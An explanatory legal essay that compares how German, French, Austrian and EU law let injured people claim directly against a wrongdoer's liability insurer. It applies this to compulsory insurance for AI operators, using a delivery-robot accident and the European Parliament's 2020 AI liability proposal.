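# The victim's direct claim against the liability insurer as a model for insuring AI operators

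## What is a direct claim against a liability insurer, and when does the law grant one?

A direct claim is an injured person's own right to compensation from the liability insurer of the person responsible. French lawyers call it the *action directe*, German lawyers the *Direktanspruch*. Liability insurance pays the damages that the insured person owes to others, but an injured person often has no legal right to claim them from the insurer. The insurance contract is between the insurer and the insured, so the victim has a right against the insurer only where a legislature or a court has created one.

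The main example is motor insurance, where anyone injured by an insured car in the European Union can claim directly from the insurer of the person responsible. Proposals to require operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, including the European Parliament's 2020 proposal on AI liability, have used motor insurance as a model. But a lawmaker can require insurance without giving victims a direct claim. German law does roughly that for most compulsory insurance, meaning liability insurance that the law requires someone to hold before carrying on an activity.

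### Three relationships

Liability law governs what the wrongdoer owes the victim. Depending on the activity, the victim must prove fault or can rely on strict liability, which requires no such proof. The insurance contract governs what the insurer owes the wrongdoer. In Germany, the insurer must free the insured from justified claims and fend off unjustified ones. The insurer and the victim initially have no legal relationship. A direct claim makes the insurer a second debtor for the same damages. The victim may then sue the wrongdoer, the insurer or both, but collects only once.

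Where no direct claim exists, the victim has to reach the insurance money through the insured. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Versicherungsvertragsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, December 2006), the government's bill for Germany's present Insurance Contract Act (*Versicherungsvertragsgesetz*, VVG), describes the steps. The victim must first establish the claim against the wrongdoer through a final judgment, an acknowledgement or a settlement that binds the insurer. The insurer then has two weeks to free the insured from the debt (§ 106), normally by paying the victim. If the insured acknowledges more than is owed, the insurer does not have to cover the excess.

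If the insurer refuses to pay because it disputes the cover, the victim must take over the insured's right against the insurer before suing. That right is an asset like any other, so the insured can assign it to the victim, or the victim can attach it to enforce the judgment. The victim then sues the insurer, possibly in a second lawsuit, on the insured's right rather than on one of the victim's own.

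The Act makes this route easier for the victim in several ways. Under § 108, the insured cannot dispose of the right against the insurer to the victim's detriment, and the insured's other creditors cannot seize it. Standard policy terms may not forbid the insured to assign the right to the victim, although an individually negotiated ban is still possible. The government explained the assignment rule by the victim's weak position, because victims often know nothing of the dealings between wrongdoer and insurer, and some wrongdoers take no interest and never notify their insurer. If the insured becomes insolvent, § 110 lets the victim be paid from the right against the insurer separately from the other creditors, so that the insurance money does not go into the general estate.

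So even without a direct claim, German law reserves the insurance money for the victim, but the victim has no short legal route to it. This usually makes no difference, because the insurer handles the claim, negotiates with the victim and pays. It matters when the wrongdoer does not respond, is bankrupt or has disappeared, or when the insurer prefers to wait for a judgment against someone else.

A duty to insure does not by itself give the victim a direct claim. It requires the operator of a risky activity to buy insurance, but the insurer still owes its performance to the operator. German lawyers, for example, must hold professional liability insurance, yet the client of a solvent lawyer has to sue the lawyer. *Direktanspruch gegen den Berufshaftpflichtversicherer* (2022), a short note in the German debt collection journal Forderungsmanagement professionell, says that the claim generally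 lies against the wrongdoer and that § 115 of the Act lists the exceptions.

### The German rule and how the Bundestag narrowed it

Section 115(1) of the Act gives the victim a direct claim in three situations. Number 1 covers insurance held to satisfy the Compulsory Insurance Act (*Pflichtversicherungsgesetz*), the statute on motor vehicles, and applies whether or not the driver is solvent and can be found. Number 2 applies when the insured is insolvent, which the Act defines by three events: a court opens insolvency proceedings, rejects the application because the assets would not cover the costs, or appoints a provisional administrator. Number 3 applies when the insured's whereabouts are unknown. In all three situations, the insurer and the insured are jointly and severally liable, and the insurer must pay in money.

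Numbers 2 and 3 apply to every kind of compulsory insurance, but only while the condition lasts. The Cologne appeal court addressed this in May 2021, in a case about an architect's professional insurer. According to Forderungsmanagement professionell, the conditions of § 115 must arise during the lawsuit or still be present then. A victim who sues the insurer of a solvent architect is therefore relying on the architect becoming insolvent before the case ends. The victim also gets no direct claim under these numbers if the insured merely ignores letters, has a known address and is not the subject of an insolvency application.

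The government had wanted a much wider direct claim. In its 2006 bill, § 115(1) listed no conditions and covered all compulsory insurance. The government argued in the Deutscher Bundestag paper that legislators always impose a duty to insure at least partly to protect victims, by giving them a debtor who is willing to negotiate, able to pay and largely protected from insolvency. The insurer takes the wrongdoer's place economically and, to a great extent, legally. Motor victims already had a direct claim under § 3 of the Compulsory Insurance Act, and the government thought this had worked well and saw no reason to limit it to road accidents.

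The government also tried to reassure insurers. It argued that the legal effects would be limited, because insurers providing compulsory cover already could not refuse a victim merely because they owed the insured nothing. It conceded that the bill would shift one risk, which concerned the deductible, the part of each loss that the insured has agreed to bear. Until then, the victim carried the risk that a bankrupt insured could not pay that part. Under the bill, the insurer would pay the full amount and have to recover the deductible from the insured. The government also anticipated an objection from the professions, and answered that a direct claim would not strain the trust between doctor and patient or lawyer and client.

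In June 2007, the Bundestag's legal committee narrowed the direct claim to two situations it considered essential for consumer protection, where the wrongdoer is insolvent or where the wrongdoer's whereabouts are unknown (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses*, 2007). The claim remained unconditional for motor insurance because European law required it.

The committee gave little explanation for such a large change. It did not dispute the government's account of why duties to insure exist, and it did not say what harm a general claim would have done. A possible argument is that victims lose little by having to sue the wrongdoer first if the wrongdoer is solvent and within reach. But the government also wanted victims to have a counterpart ready to negotiate, and a solvent wrongdoer who denies everything is not one. At the end of the deliberations, government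 representatives noted that the committee had confirmed about 98 per cent of the original provisions, though the general direct claim was not among them. The new Act took effect on 1 January 2008.

### Voluntary cover: the tattoo case

The wording of the committee's compromise leaves unclear whether a victim also has a direct claim against the insurer of an insolvent business whose insurance was purely voluntary. Number 1 of § 115(1) expressly refers to the motor insurance statute, whereas number 2 mentions only an insolvent policyholder.

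On 2 August 2011, the Bremen appeal court decided a case in which a man had sued a tattoo remover in the local court for a foot injury that he attributed to the treatment (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht in Bremen, 2011). The business had liability insurance, although no law required it. When insolvency proceedings opened over the business's assets, the man extended his action to the insurer, relying on § 115(1) number 2. The Bremen courts had jurisdiction over the tattoo remover and the Cologne courts over the insurer, so he asked the appeal court to designate Bremen as the court for both.

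The judges refused to designate a common court. They could do so only if the claimant had plausibly shown that the two defendants belonged in one lawsuit, and he had not, because he had no direct claim against the insurer. They argued first that § 115 stands in the section of the Act headed "compulsory insurance". They also argued that the legislature imposes compulsory insurance at least partly to protect victims, while a business buys voluntary insurance solely to protect its own assets against claims. Number 2 is worded more broadly than number 1, but the court read it as adding only compulsory insurance outside the motor statute, such as that of doctors and lawyers.

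The decision carries limited weight because it only rules on which court should hear a case. It also relies on the reasons for the 2006 bill, which explained a version of § 115 that the Bundestag did not pass. That matters little on this point, since both versions stood in the same section of the Act. The committee's report, read in full, also supports the court. Its detailed reasons refer loosely to the direct claim "in liability insurance", which the claimant might have usefully quoted, but the summary on the first page of the Deutscher Bundestag report ties the change to compulsory insurance.

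The argument from purpose is weaker than the argument from structure, because §§ 108 and 110 also protect the victim's access to the money under voluntary policies. Even if a tattoo remover buys insurance only for selfish reasons, the injured man in Bremen could still have sought separate satisfaction under § 110. Under the English Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, by contrast, an insolvent person's rights against the insurer pass to the victim whether or not the insurance was compulsory. *Der Direktanspruch im deutschen und englischen Haftpflichtversicherungsrecht* (Bangert 2018) compares the two systems and proposes reforms to the German claim that would protect injured people better.

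### Nuclear operators

A legislature can require cover for an extreme hazard without granting a direct claim, as German nuclear law does. The Atomic Energy Act (*Atomgesetz*) obliges operators of nuclear installations to prove that they have funds to meet their liability. A 2010 research paper of the Deutscher Bundestag locates the rules on this cover in §§ 13 to 15 of the Act. Operators may use liability insurance or another form of security. If they choose insurance, § 14 applies some victim-protecting provisions of the Insurance Contract Act but expressly excludes the direct claim under § 115 of that Act.

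That reservation matters most when the operator is bankrupt, which is the situation § 115(1) number 2 exists for. Even then, someone injured in a nuclear accident cannot sue the insurer. This exclusion is perhaps easier to bear because the state has its own duty to indemnify, which backs up the operator's cover. An AI statute would not necessarily come with such a backstop.

### France: the claim follows the liability

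In French law, by contrast, Article L124-3 of the Insurance Code gives the injured third party a direct claim against the insurer that covers the civil liability of the person responsible. The article does not limit the claim to compulsory policies or require that the person responsible be insolvent or have disappeared. A victim can therefore claim directly under a voluntary business policy, such as one held by a tattoo remover.

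The courts recognised this rule long before the legislature enacted it. A statute of 28 May 1913 gave accident victims a priority right over the insurance money, so that they no longer had to share it with the wrongdoer's other creditors. In 1926 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, inferred from this priority that victims could sue the insurer directly. The Insurance Contract Act of 1930 then forbade the insurer to pay anyone other than the victim until the victim had been compensated. Like the 1913 statute, the Act did not mention an action against the insurer, and the courts continued to allow one.

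In a judgment of 28 March 1939, the Cour de cassation based the victim's direct claim on the right to reparation for the harm, and this is still its basis. The claim depends on the existence of an insurance contract and cannot exceed the contract's limits, but liability law determines who may claim. Since a 2000 decision of the same court, the victim has not had to bring the insured into the proceedings. The legislature added an express direct claim to Article L124-3 only in December 2007, within weeks of the promulgation of the German Act that limited such claims to a few cases.

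French and German law are closer than they appear on who should receive the insurance money, because both keep it from the wrongdoer's other creditors. The French courts concluded from this that the victim should be able to claim it directly, whatever the insured's reason for buying the policy. The Bremen judges in Germany treated that reason as decisive. The difference matters in practice for AI operators because much of their insurance today is voluntary, and a French victim can claim on it without waiting for a new statute.

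### The European minimum for motor vehicles

For motor accidents, Article 18 of Directive 2009/103/EC, the EU's motor insurance directive, requires Member States to give every person injured in an accident involving an insured vehicle a direct right of action against the insurer of the person responsible. Germany introduced such a claim in 1965, well before EU law required it. The Directive presupposes liability, and national law determines who is liable and for what.

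The EU Court of Justice addressed how much an insurer must pay on a direct claim in case C-618/21, decided on 30 March 2023. Owners of damaged cars in Poland had sued the responsible drivers' insurers for the hypothetical cost of repairs, meaning what repairs would cost whether or not the owners had them done. The insurers wanted to pay only the actual loss in value. Under Polish law, an owner could ask the driver to have the car restored but could get only money from the insurer.

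The Court accepted that a state may limit the direct claim to money, so the insurer need not arrange the repair itself. But the rules for calculating and paying that money must not exclude or reduce the insurer's obligation to cover everything that the person responsible owes the victim under national liability law. The direct claim may therefore differ in form from the claim against the driver, but the insurer may not use that difference to pay less than the compulsory cover requires. National law decides whether hypothetical repair costs are recoverable at all.

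This is a stronger right than merely being able to write to the insurer, which matters when a proposal uses motor insurance as its model. The Court could give the claim that content because it read the Directive's duty to insure (Article 3) together with its direct claim (Article 18). A law with only a duty to insure would let each Member State decide whether victims can claim directly against the insurer.

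### A delivery robot on the pavement

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. The robot weighs 35 kilograms and travels at walking pace, so the EU motor directive does not apply. Under the directive, a machine heavier than 25 kilograms counts as a vehicle only above 14 kilometres per hour. The operator is liable, its insurance covers the accident, and the only open question is whom the pedestrian can sue. "Compulsory" here means that a new statute, separate from the motor insurance Act, requires robot operators to insure.

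| The operator is | Germany, voluntary insurance | Germany, compulsory insurance | France, voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| solvent | operator only | operator only | operator and insurer |
| insolvent | operator's estate, with separate satisfaction from the insurance | operator's estate and insurer | operator's estate and insurer |
| untraceable | operator only | operator and insurer | operator and insurer |

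In Germany, a new duty to insure would make it more likely that the operator is insured, but the pedestrian still could not demand payment from the insurer as long as the operator is solvent. She could if the legislature placed the duty in the Compulsory Insurance Act, because § 115(1) number 1 refers to that statute by name. The legislature could also add a direct claim to the robot statute, or exclude one, as nuclear law does. Two German laws could therefore impose the same duty to insure but give her different rights against the insurer.

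If the insurance is voluntary and the operator is insolvent, the victim is in the same position as the Bremen claimant. She has to establish her claim against the estate and then collect from the operator's right against the insurer. If the operator has disappeared, German procedure allows her to serve the lawsuit by public notice, obtain a judgment against the absent defendant and attach the right against the insurer. That can work, but it takes time and may require a second lawsuit, and she has nobody to tell her what the policy contains.

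The German text also fits a business least well when the operator cannot be traced. Section 115(1) number 3 refers to a person's whereabouts (*Aufenthalt*), and it is not obvious how a court should apply that word to a company that has emptied its office but still appears in the commercial register. In either country, a direct claim does not help a pedestrian who never learns whose robot hit her, because she cannot name the insurer. For motor vehicles, a guarantee fund compensates the victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

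## What can the insurer still plead against the victim?

An insurer can resist a direct claim on three grounds. It can dispute the insured's liability. It can rely on a policy defence, a contractual reason not to pay, such as an unpaid premium or a breach of the insured's duties. Or it can rely on a risk exclusion, a term that leaves a kind of harm outside the cover from the start.

The insurer can always argue that the insured is not liable, because a direct claim only makes the insurer a second debtor for a debt that must exist under liability law. *Third-party liability insurance* (BaFin, 2025) gives the example of small children. In Germany, a child under seven, or under ten in road traffic, owes no damages, so the child's liability insurance does not pay either.

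The value of the direct claim depends largely on whether lawmakers let policy defences and risk exclusions apply against the victim too. If all of them apply, the victim can sue a solvent company but loses whenever the insured has neglected its duties under the policy, and an operator that fails to pay its premiums may well neglect safety too.

### Policy defences in German compulsory insurance

Under § 117(1) of the Insurance Contract Act (VVG), an insurer that is wholly or partly released from its obligation to the insured remains liable to the victim. Unpaid premiums can release the insurer. According to CMS's guide *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*, a deliberate increase in the risk can too.

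This rule nearly excluded most victims. The version of § 117(1) printed in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Reform des Versicherungsvertragsrechts* (2007) protected only the direct claim under § 115. That wording came from the government's bill, but the legal committee had since narrowed the direct claim, so victims without one would have lost the protection they had under the old Act. In a further Deutscher Bundestag report of October 2007, the committee called this result unintended and proposed the present wording, which protects victims whether or not they have a direct claim. The Bundestag made the change before the Act took effect.

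German law separates the victim's right to sue the insurer from the bar on policy defences. The client of a solvent architect has to sue the architect, not the insurer, but the insurer still cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the architect broke the insurance contract. The law treats the architect's right against the insurer as still existing for the client's benefit.

The committee corrected the rule on deductibles in the same way. Under § 114(2), the insurer must pay the victim the full amount, regardless of the insured's deductible. The insurer also may not subtract unpaid premiums from the compensation (§ 121). The victim has duties, such as giving the insurer information about the accident and the loss. If she culpably fails to comply after a written warning, the insurer owes only what it would have owed had she complied (§ 120).

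All of this applies only to compulsory insurance. Under a voluntary policy, the victim who seizes the insured's right takes it with its defects.

### When the contract has ended

When a contract has expired or was never valid, the insurer may no longer be collecting a premium, but section 117(2) still protects the victim for a limited period. The insurer can invoke the end of the contract against her only one month after notifying the competent authority, and that month cannot start before the contract ends. For cars, the authority can use the month to take the vehicle off the road. If the authority received confirmation of a new policy before the accident, the old insurer is free of the claim even if the month has not passed.

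Under the last sentence of § 117(2), the whole paragraph does not apply if no authority has the task of receiving these notices, and the insurer can then plead the end of the contract from the first day. A statute requiring insurance for delivery robots would therefore have to name such an authority, preferably one that can stop an uninsured robot.

### How much a released insurer must pay

When the insurer has to pay only because of these rules, § 117(3) limits its liability to the minimum sum the law prescribes, even if the insured bought higher cover. If the statute requiring the insurance names no sum, § 114(1) sets the minimum at €250,000 per insured event and €1 million per year. If an operator with a €5 million policy loses its cover by breaching the insurance contract, the victim may therefore be able to claim only €250,000 from the insurer.

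The insurer pays only within the risk it assumed, so it can also plead risk exclusions against the victim. The standard example is § 103, under which the insurer owes nothing if the policyholder caused the harm intentionally and unlawfully. German courts treat this rule as a limit of the cover, so it binds the victim even in compulsory insurance. In motor insurance, the guarantee fund then compensates her.

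Finally, the released insurer owes nothing to the extent that the victim can recover from another insurer that covers her loss or from a social insurer. German lawyers read "social insurer" broadly here. In a judgment of October 2017, reproduced by Omnilex (2017), the Federal Court of Justice noted that the term in § 117(3) includes the Federal Employment Agency as provider of unemployment insurance. A victim with statutory health insurance would get her treatment from the health insurer and could claim from the liability insurer only what remains, such as compensation for pain.

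Motor law restricts this referral. Under § 3 of the Compulsory Insurance Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz as *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter* (1965), the insurer may not refer the victim to others if it was released because the vehicle broke the construction and operating rules, or because the driver was unauthorised or had no licence. Unpaid premiums are not on that list, so a motor insurer released for non-payment may still make the referral.

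### Recourse against the insured

Section 116 determines which of the two joint debtors ultimately bears the loss. If the insurer owed the insured cover, the insurer bears the loss alone. If a policy defence released the insurer from that duty, the insured bears the loss alone, and the insurer can recover from the insured what it paid and any expenses it could reasonably consider necessary. Where the victim had no direct claim, § 117(5) transfers her claim against the insured to the insurer, with the same result.

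When the insurer seeks recourse, the insured cannot easily reopen the victim's case. Under § 124(2), a judgment, acknowledgement or settlement between the victim and the insurer also binds the insured, unless the insurer culpably failed to fend off unjustified claims or to limit the loss. This exception gives the insurer a reason to defend the case properly even though the insured will eventually pay.

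### The ten-year end point

Under § 115(2), the direct claim becomes time-barred at the same time as the claim against the insured, but no later than ten years after the harm occurs. Once the victim has notified the insurer, time stops running until she receives its decision in writing. That suspension also applies to her claim against the insured.

In a judgment that the DGUV reprinted as *Urteil des BGH vom 09.01.2007* (2007), the Federal Court of Justice decided whether the ten-year limit also ends the claim against the wrongdoer. A 16-year-old passenger was seriously injured in a car accident in May 1983. A public pension insurer paid him €7,352.42, but its recovery department learned of the accident only in May 2004 and sued the driver a year later. Under the provision that preceded § 115(2), the direct claim had ended in 1993. The driver argued that the claim against him had ended too.

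The judges rejected the driver's reading. The legislature had introduced the direct claim to protect accident victims better, but that reading would have left them worse off than having no direct claim at all, since the claim against a wrongdoer could run for thirty years. After the direct claim expires at ten years, a victim can still sue the wrongdoer and seize any right to cover that the wrongdoer has against the insurer.

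However, a final judgment dismissing the claim against the insurer also benefits the insured (now § 124(1)), and the appeal court in the 1983 case thought this held even where the claim was dismissed only because of the ten-year limit. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that the outcome could depend on whom the victim sues first. A victim who has missed the limit is therefore better off suing the wrongdoer.

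### France: a wide claim with most of its defences

The French direct claim is wider than the German one but protects victims less against policy defences. Article L112-6 of the Insurance Code lets the insurer raise against a third party the defences it has against the policyholder. The victim's direct claim therefore fails if cover was suspended for non-payment before the accident, or if the contract is void because the policyholder deliberately misdescribed the risk. Breaches by the insured after the accident, such as late notification, generally do not defeat the claim, because Article R124-1 requires liability policies to provide that forfeiture for such breaches does not bind injured people.

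Motor insurance is stricter on the insurer. Article R211-13 bars it from pleading the deductible, most forfeitures, the proportional reduction for an inaccurate description of the risk, and certain exclusions, including the one for unlicensed drivers. The insurer pays on behalf of the person responsible and can then recover the money from them. But it can still plead that cover was properly suspended for unpaid premiums, in which case the victim has to turn to the guarantee fund. A German motor insurer would have to pay her itself, subject to the referral. Since 2019, Article L211-7-1 has also barred French motor insurers from pleading that the policy is void.

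The French rule on time limits is also more generous to the victim than the German one in one respect. German law cuts off the direct claim before the underlying liability ends. The Cour de cassation traditionally gave the victim as long to sue the insurer as to sue the person responsible, and let her sue the insurer even later for as long as the insured could still claim on the policy.

### The EU minimum for motor victims

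The EU motor insurance directive, 2009/103/EC, limits policy defences and exclusions. Under Article 13, insurers cannot rely against victims on clauses that exclude driving by people without authorisation or a licence, or by people who break the statutory technical requirements on the vehicle's condition and safety. The insurer may plead lack of authorisation only against someone who voluntarily got into a vehicle knowing it was stolen. Article 17 forbids insurers to make an injured person bear any excess (deductible).

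The Court of Justice has treated this list as a minimum and interpreted the exception narrowly. In *Bernáldez* (C-129/94, 1996), a case about a drunk driver, it held that a compulsory motor insurer could not rely on statutory provisions or contract clauses to refuse compensation to third parties. It extended this rule to void policies in *Fidelidade* (C-287/16, 2017), where Portuguese law treated a motor policy as void because the policyholder had given false information about the car's owner and usual driver.

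In a 2024 French case (C-236/23), that protection covered even an injured passenger who was himself the policyholder and had made the false statement about the usual driver. The insurer could not plead against him that the policy was void unless the national court found an abuse of rights. The distinction between a policy defence and an exclusion therefore matters much less now for motor victims, but it still matters fully for victims of a machine outside the directive, like the delivery robot.

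### A claim created only by contract

A business and its insurer can also create a direct claim by agreeing in the policy that injured people may claim from the insurer. In Austria this would be a contract for the benefit of a third party. Under § 882 of the Civil Code, the insurer can raise all defences from the contract against the victim, so she gains a solvent defendant but has no stronger right than the insured.

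Austrian motor victims are in a much better position because statute protects them. *KHVG § 24*, a provision of the motor insurance act reproduced on versich.at, keeps the insurer liable to the victim in almost the same words as Germany's § 117(1). It protects her for three months after notice that the contract has ended, compared with one month in Germany. An AI company that advertises a policy with a direct claim for the public may be offering something useful, but that claim lacks the statutory protection that motor victims have.

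### The robot again: an update, a premium and an exclusion

Suppose a German robot statute requires the operator to insure and gives the pedestrian with the broken wrist a direct claim against the insurer. The policy obliges the operator to install safety updates within two weeks. The operator deliberately skips one to save money, and the old software causes the accident. The insurer no longer has to cover the operator, but under § 117(1) it must still pay the pedestrian, up to the minimum sum and minus what her health insurer provides. It can then recover the payment from the operator.

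If the operator has instead ignored a premium reminder and its deadline, the result is the same while the contract continues. Once the insurer has terminated the contract, the result depends on the notice to the authority. Under a voluntary policy in Germany, either defence would defeat the victim's claim. In France, suspended cover would defeat her direct claim. If the operator had innocently failed to report an increased risk, the insurer there could reduce her compensation in proportion to the shortfall between the premium paid and the premium due.

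Now suppose the operator has paid every premium and installed every update, but the policy excludes all harm caused by artificial intelligence, as some policies now do. § 117(1) does not help the pedestrian here, because it preserves an obligation from which the insurer was released. This insurer never took on the risk, and § 117(3) limits its liability to the risk it assumed. So even a statute that barred every policy defence could leave her unable to recover anything from the insurer.

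Her remaining argument is § 114(2), which lets a policy define compulsory cover only so far as this does not endanger the purpose of the duty to insure. Excluding all AI harm from a policy sold to satisfy an AI insurance duty would defeat that purpose, so a court would probably disregard the exclusion. The outcome is less clear for narrower exclusions. An insurer might exclude accidents after a hacking attack, or after the manufacturer has changed the model, and argue that plenty of cover remains. A court would have to decide this after the accident, and the pedestrian would bear the risk of losing the lawsuit.

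Insurers could also try to turn a duty into an exclusion by writing that robots with outdated software are not covered. German courts treat such a clause as a duty if in substance it demands careful conduct from the insured, however the insurer has worded it, and § 117(1) then applies. This protects the victim if the operator missed an update, but not if the policy excludes AI in general, because an operator of AI robots cannot avoid that exclusion by being careful.

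Motor law deals with the problem by fixing the minimum cover in advance. Under § 4 of the Compulsory Insurance Act, the Ministry of Justice defines this cover by regulation. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2021/2118* (Bundesgesetzblatt 2024) added a more compact model, § 5d, for motor sport events. The policy must give injured third parties a claim against the insurer equivalent to the one in § 115 and cover at least €7.5 million for personal injury. It may exclude liability only for injuries to participating drivers and damage to the vehicles they drive. An AI statute built like this would leave the insurer little room to exclude AI from cover.

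### Who pays for the insured's misconduct?

Insurers can object that these rules make them pay for misconduct they never agreed to cover. They set the premium for an operator that pays on time and maintains its robots, but they must also compensate the victims of one that does neither. The German insurers' association (GDV) raised a related complaint in its comments on the reform plans, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht* (2004). Motor insurers could cancel provisional cover retroactively if the customer failed to pay the premium, and the association warned that losing this right would burden them considerably. This complaint was about premium defaults and was not a general objection to protecting victims.

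In principle, the operator still pays for its own misconduct because the insurer has recourse against it. In practice, the insurer can recover only what the operator's assets cover. In German compulsory insurance outside motor, direct claims arise mainly when the insured is insolvent and there is little left to recover. German motor regulations cap recourse at €5,000 for most breaches of duty before the accident, so the insurer bears most of the cost when injuries are serious.

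It is better for insurers to price the risk of operator misconduct into premiums than to plead that misconduct against the victim. An insurer can spread the expected cost over all its customers, and it can inspect operators, charge more for poor maintenance or refuse to insure them. The victim can do none of this. German motor insurers manage to price this risk even though § 5 of the Compulsory Insurance Act obliges them to accept most applicants. But they have decades of accident data, while an insurer of delivery robots has to guess how often operators will skip updates and what the resulting accidents will cost. A lawmaker who bars the insurer's defences therefore has to consider that it may charge high premiums or decline to offer the cover.

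## Would the European Parliament's 2020 proposal have given victims a direct claim?

No. The proposal would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, but it left the victim's rights against the insurer to national law. A French victim could have sued the insurer directly, while a German victim would usually have had to sue the operator.

### What the Parliament asked for

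In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* of 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and attached a draft. The Parliament normally cannot introduce legislation itself. Members backed the request by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. The Commission never proposed the regulation.

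The draft treats AI systems differently according to risk. An annex was to list every high-risk system, and Article 4 makes the operators of those systems strictly liable. They cannot escape liability by proving that they were careful or that the system acted autonomously, and only force majeure excuses them. Operators of all other systems are liable only if they were at fault, which the draft presumes unless they disprove it. The duty to insure applies only to the listed systems.

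"Operator" covers two kinds of business. The frontend operator has a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, so it also has a degree of control over the risk. For the delivery robot, the delivery company would be the frontend operator, and a software company that keeps updating the robot's navigation could be the backend operator. Article 11 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the pedestrian can claim her whole loss from either.

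Article 4(4) requires the frontend operator to have liability insurance for the system's operations and the backend operator to cover its services through business or product liability insurance. Both policies must be adequate for the compensation that the regulation prescribes. Existing compulsory insurance and "voluntary corporate insurance funds", which the draft does not define, also satisfy the duty if they cover those amounts. If such a fund is money that a company sets aside for claims, the victim has no insurer to sue.

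### A motor insurance model without the direct claim

Paragraph 24 of the resolution cites the motor insurance directive as a reason to require operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance. The draft regulation adopts the directive's duty to insure, but not its direct claim (Article 18) or its rules that stop insurers from relying on certain exclusions and deductibles against victims. Article 1 of the draft limits it to claims against operators.

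Article 12(4) comes closest to giving victims a direct claim. Under it, if the operator's insurer compensates the victim, her claims against others for the same damage pass to the insurer, up to the amount it paid. But the article does not give her a right to demand payment from the insurer. It presupposes only that insurers pay victims, which they routinely do on the insured's behalf without owing the victims anything themselves.

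No article bars policy defences either. Article 2(2) voids agreements between an operator and a victim that limit the victim's rights under the regulation. An insurance policy is an agreement between the operator and the insurer, so Article 2(2) does not affect it.

The EU Court of Justice might have filled part of this gap. In *Bernáldez* (1996), it derived its bar on contractual defences from the duty to insure and its protective purpose, although the motor directives did not yet contain a general direct claim. It could have read Article 4(4) similarly, since recital 21 presents insurance as a means of getting effective compensation to victims. But in *Bernáldez* the Court could also draw on a list of ineffective exclusion clauses in the motor directives, and the AI draft has no such list. The direct claim itself came into EU motor law through legislation, in 2000 for accidents abroad and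 in 2005 for all motor accidents, so an AI victim could not have counted on a court to create it.

### The same accident in Germany and France

If the regulation had become law and its annex had listed delivery robots, the operator's policy would presumably have counted as compulsory insurance in Germany. The pedestrian would have had a direct claim only if the operator was insolvent or untraceable, but that claim would have been protected against policy defences. The insurer's minimum liability would probably have followed the amounts in the regulation, which are much higher than the German default of €250,000. But the draft names no authority to receive notice that a policy has ended, so the pedestrian might have had no protection after the contract ended.

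In France, the victim could have sued the operator's insurer even if the operator was solvent, but her claim would have failed if the insurer had suspended cover for unpaid premiums before the accident. The French rules that protect motor victims from other policy defences would not have applied to a robot outside the motor regime.

Recital 24 calls for full harmonisation of liability for AI systems, to give citizens consistent rights across the Union. The draft would have harmonised claims against operators, but a victim's right to sue the insurer could still have depended on the law governing the policy. Under Article 18 of the Rome II Regulation, which determines the law for cross-border accidents, a victim may sue the insurer directly if either the law governing the liability or the law governing the insurance contract allows it. A pedestrian in Germany might have had a direct claim because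 the robot's operator had bought its policy under French law.

### Three victims and one cap

Article 5 limits compensation to €2 million for death and bodily harm and €1 million for property damage and significant immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. People harmed by the same operation of the same system share these amounts in proportion to their losses.

Suppose one operation of a machine injures three people, whose losses are €1 million, €1 million and €2 million. The losses total €4 million and the cap is €2 million, so each person receives half of their loss.

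| Victim | Loss | Compensation under Article 5(2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | €1 million | €0.5 million |
| Second | €1 million | €0.5 million |
| Third | €2 million | €1 million |
| Total | €4 million | €2 million |

A direct claim would not have changed these figures, because the insurer owes the victim no more than the insured does. For comparison, EU law requires motor policies to cover at least €6.45 million per accident for personal injury, or €1.3 million per victim.

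The draft's explanation for the low cap is inconsistent with how the cap works. Recital 16 justifies a lower ceiling than in product liability law because the regulation concerns harm to a single person from a single operation. Article 5(2), however, expressly reduces the three victims' combined compensation, whereas all three would receive full compensation if the cap applied to each person separately. A court would have had to follow the article rather than the recital.

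The draft also leaves unclear whether the third victim could recover her other €1 million by proving fault under national law. Article 2(3) preserves claims under contract, product liability and several other areas of law, but does not mention ordinary fault liability. Even if she could recover it, the operator would not have had to insure that €1 million. The draft does not explain how to divide the money if one victim sues years after the others. The operator might already have paid the first two in full, leaving nothing for the third.

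### Thirty years against ten

Article 7 of the proposal would have allowed victims 30 years from the date of the harm to bring claims concerning life, health or physical integrity. Under the German ten-year limit on direct claims, someone injured in 2028 could sue the operator until 2058 but could not sue the insurer directly after 2038, even if the operator was insolvent. She would then have to reach the insurance money through the operator's right to cover.

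Article 7 would not have extended the German time limit, since it concerns claims against operators under Article 4(1). In France, where the time limit for the direct claim traditionally follows that of the liability claim, the victim would probably have had 30 years against the insurer too.

The long period could also leave some victims without cover, because some liability policies cover only claims made during the policy period, whenever the accident happened. If an operator had such a policy in 2028 and went out of business in 2035, a victim who first claimed in 2045 might have no insurer to claim against. The draft requires adequate insurance for operations but does not say whether this kind of policy is enough.

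### Which insurer could the victim find?

A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may see the delivery company's name on its side, but she is unlikely to know that a software company in another country updates its navigation, or who insures either company. The motor insurance directive requires Member States to run information centres that identify a car's insurer from its registration number. The AI draft provides for no similar register and does not require operators to tell victims who insures them.

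Joint liability helps the victim because she needs to find only one solvent operator. Suppose a delivery company and a software company had equal control over the risk, and she claims her loss of €30,000 from the delivery company. Under Article 12(2), the delivery company can recover €15,000 from the software company, but only after paying her in full. If the software company cannot pay, the delivery company bears the shortfall.

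The result is less clear if the delivery company's insurer pays the €30,000. On a literal reading of Article 12(4), the insurer takes over her whole claim against the software company, which is also liable for €30,000. The insurer could then recover twice as much as the delivery company could have. A court would probably limit the insurer to €15,000, but the draft should have included that limit.

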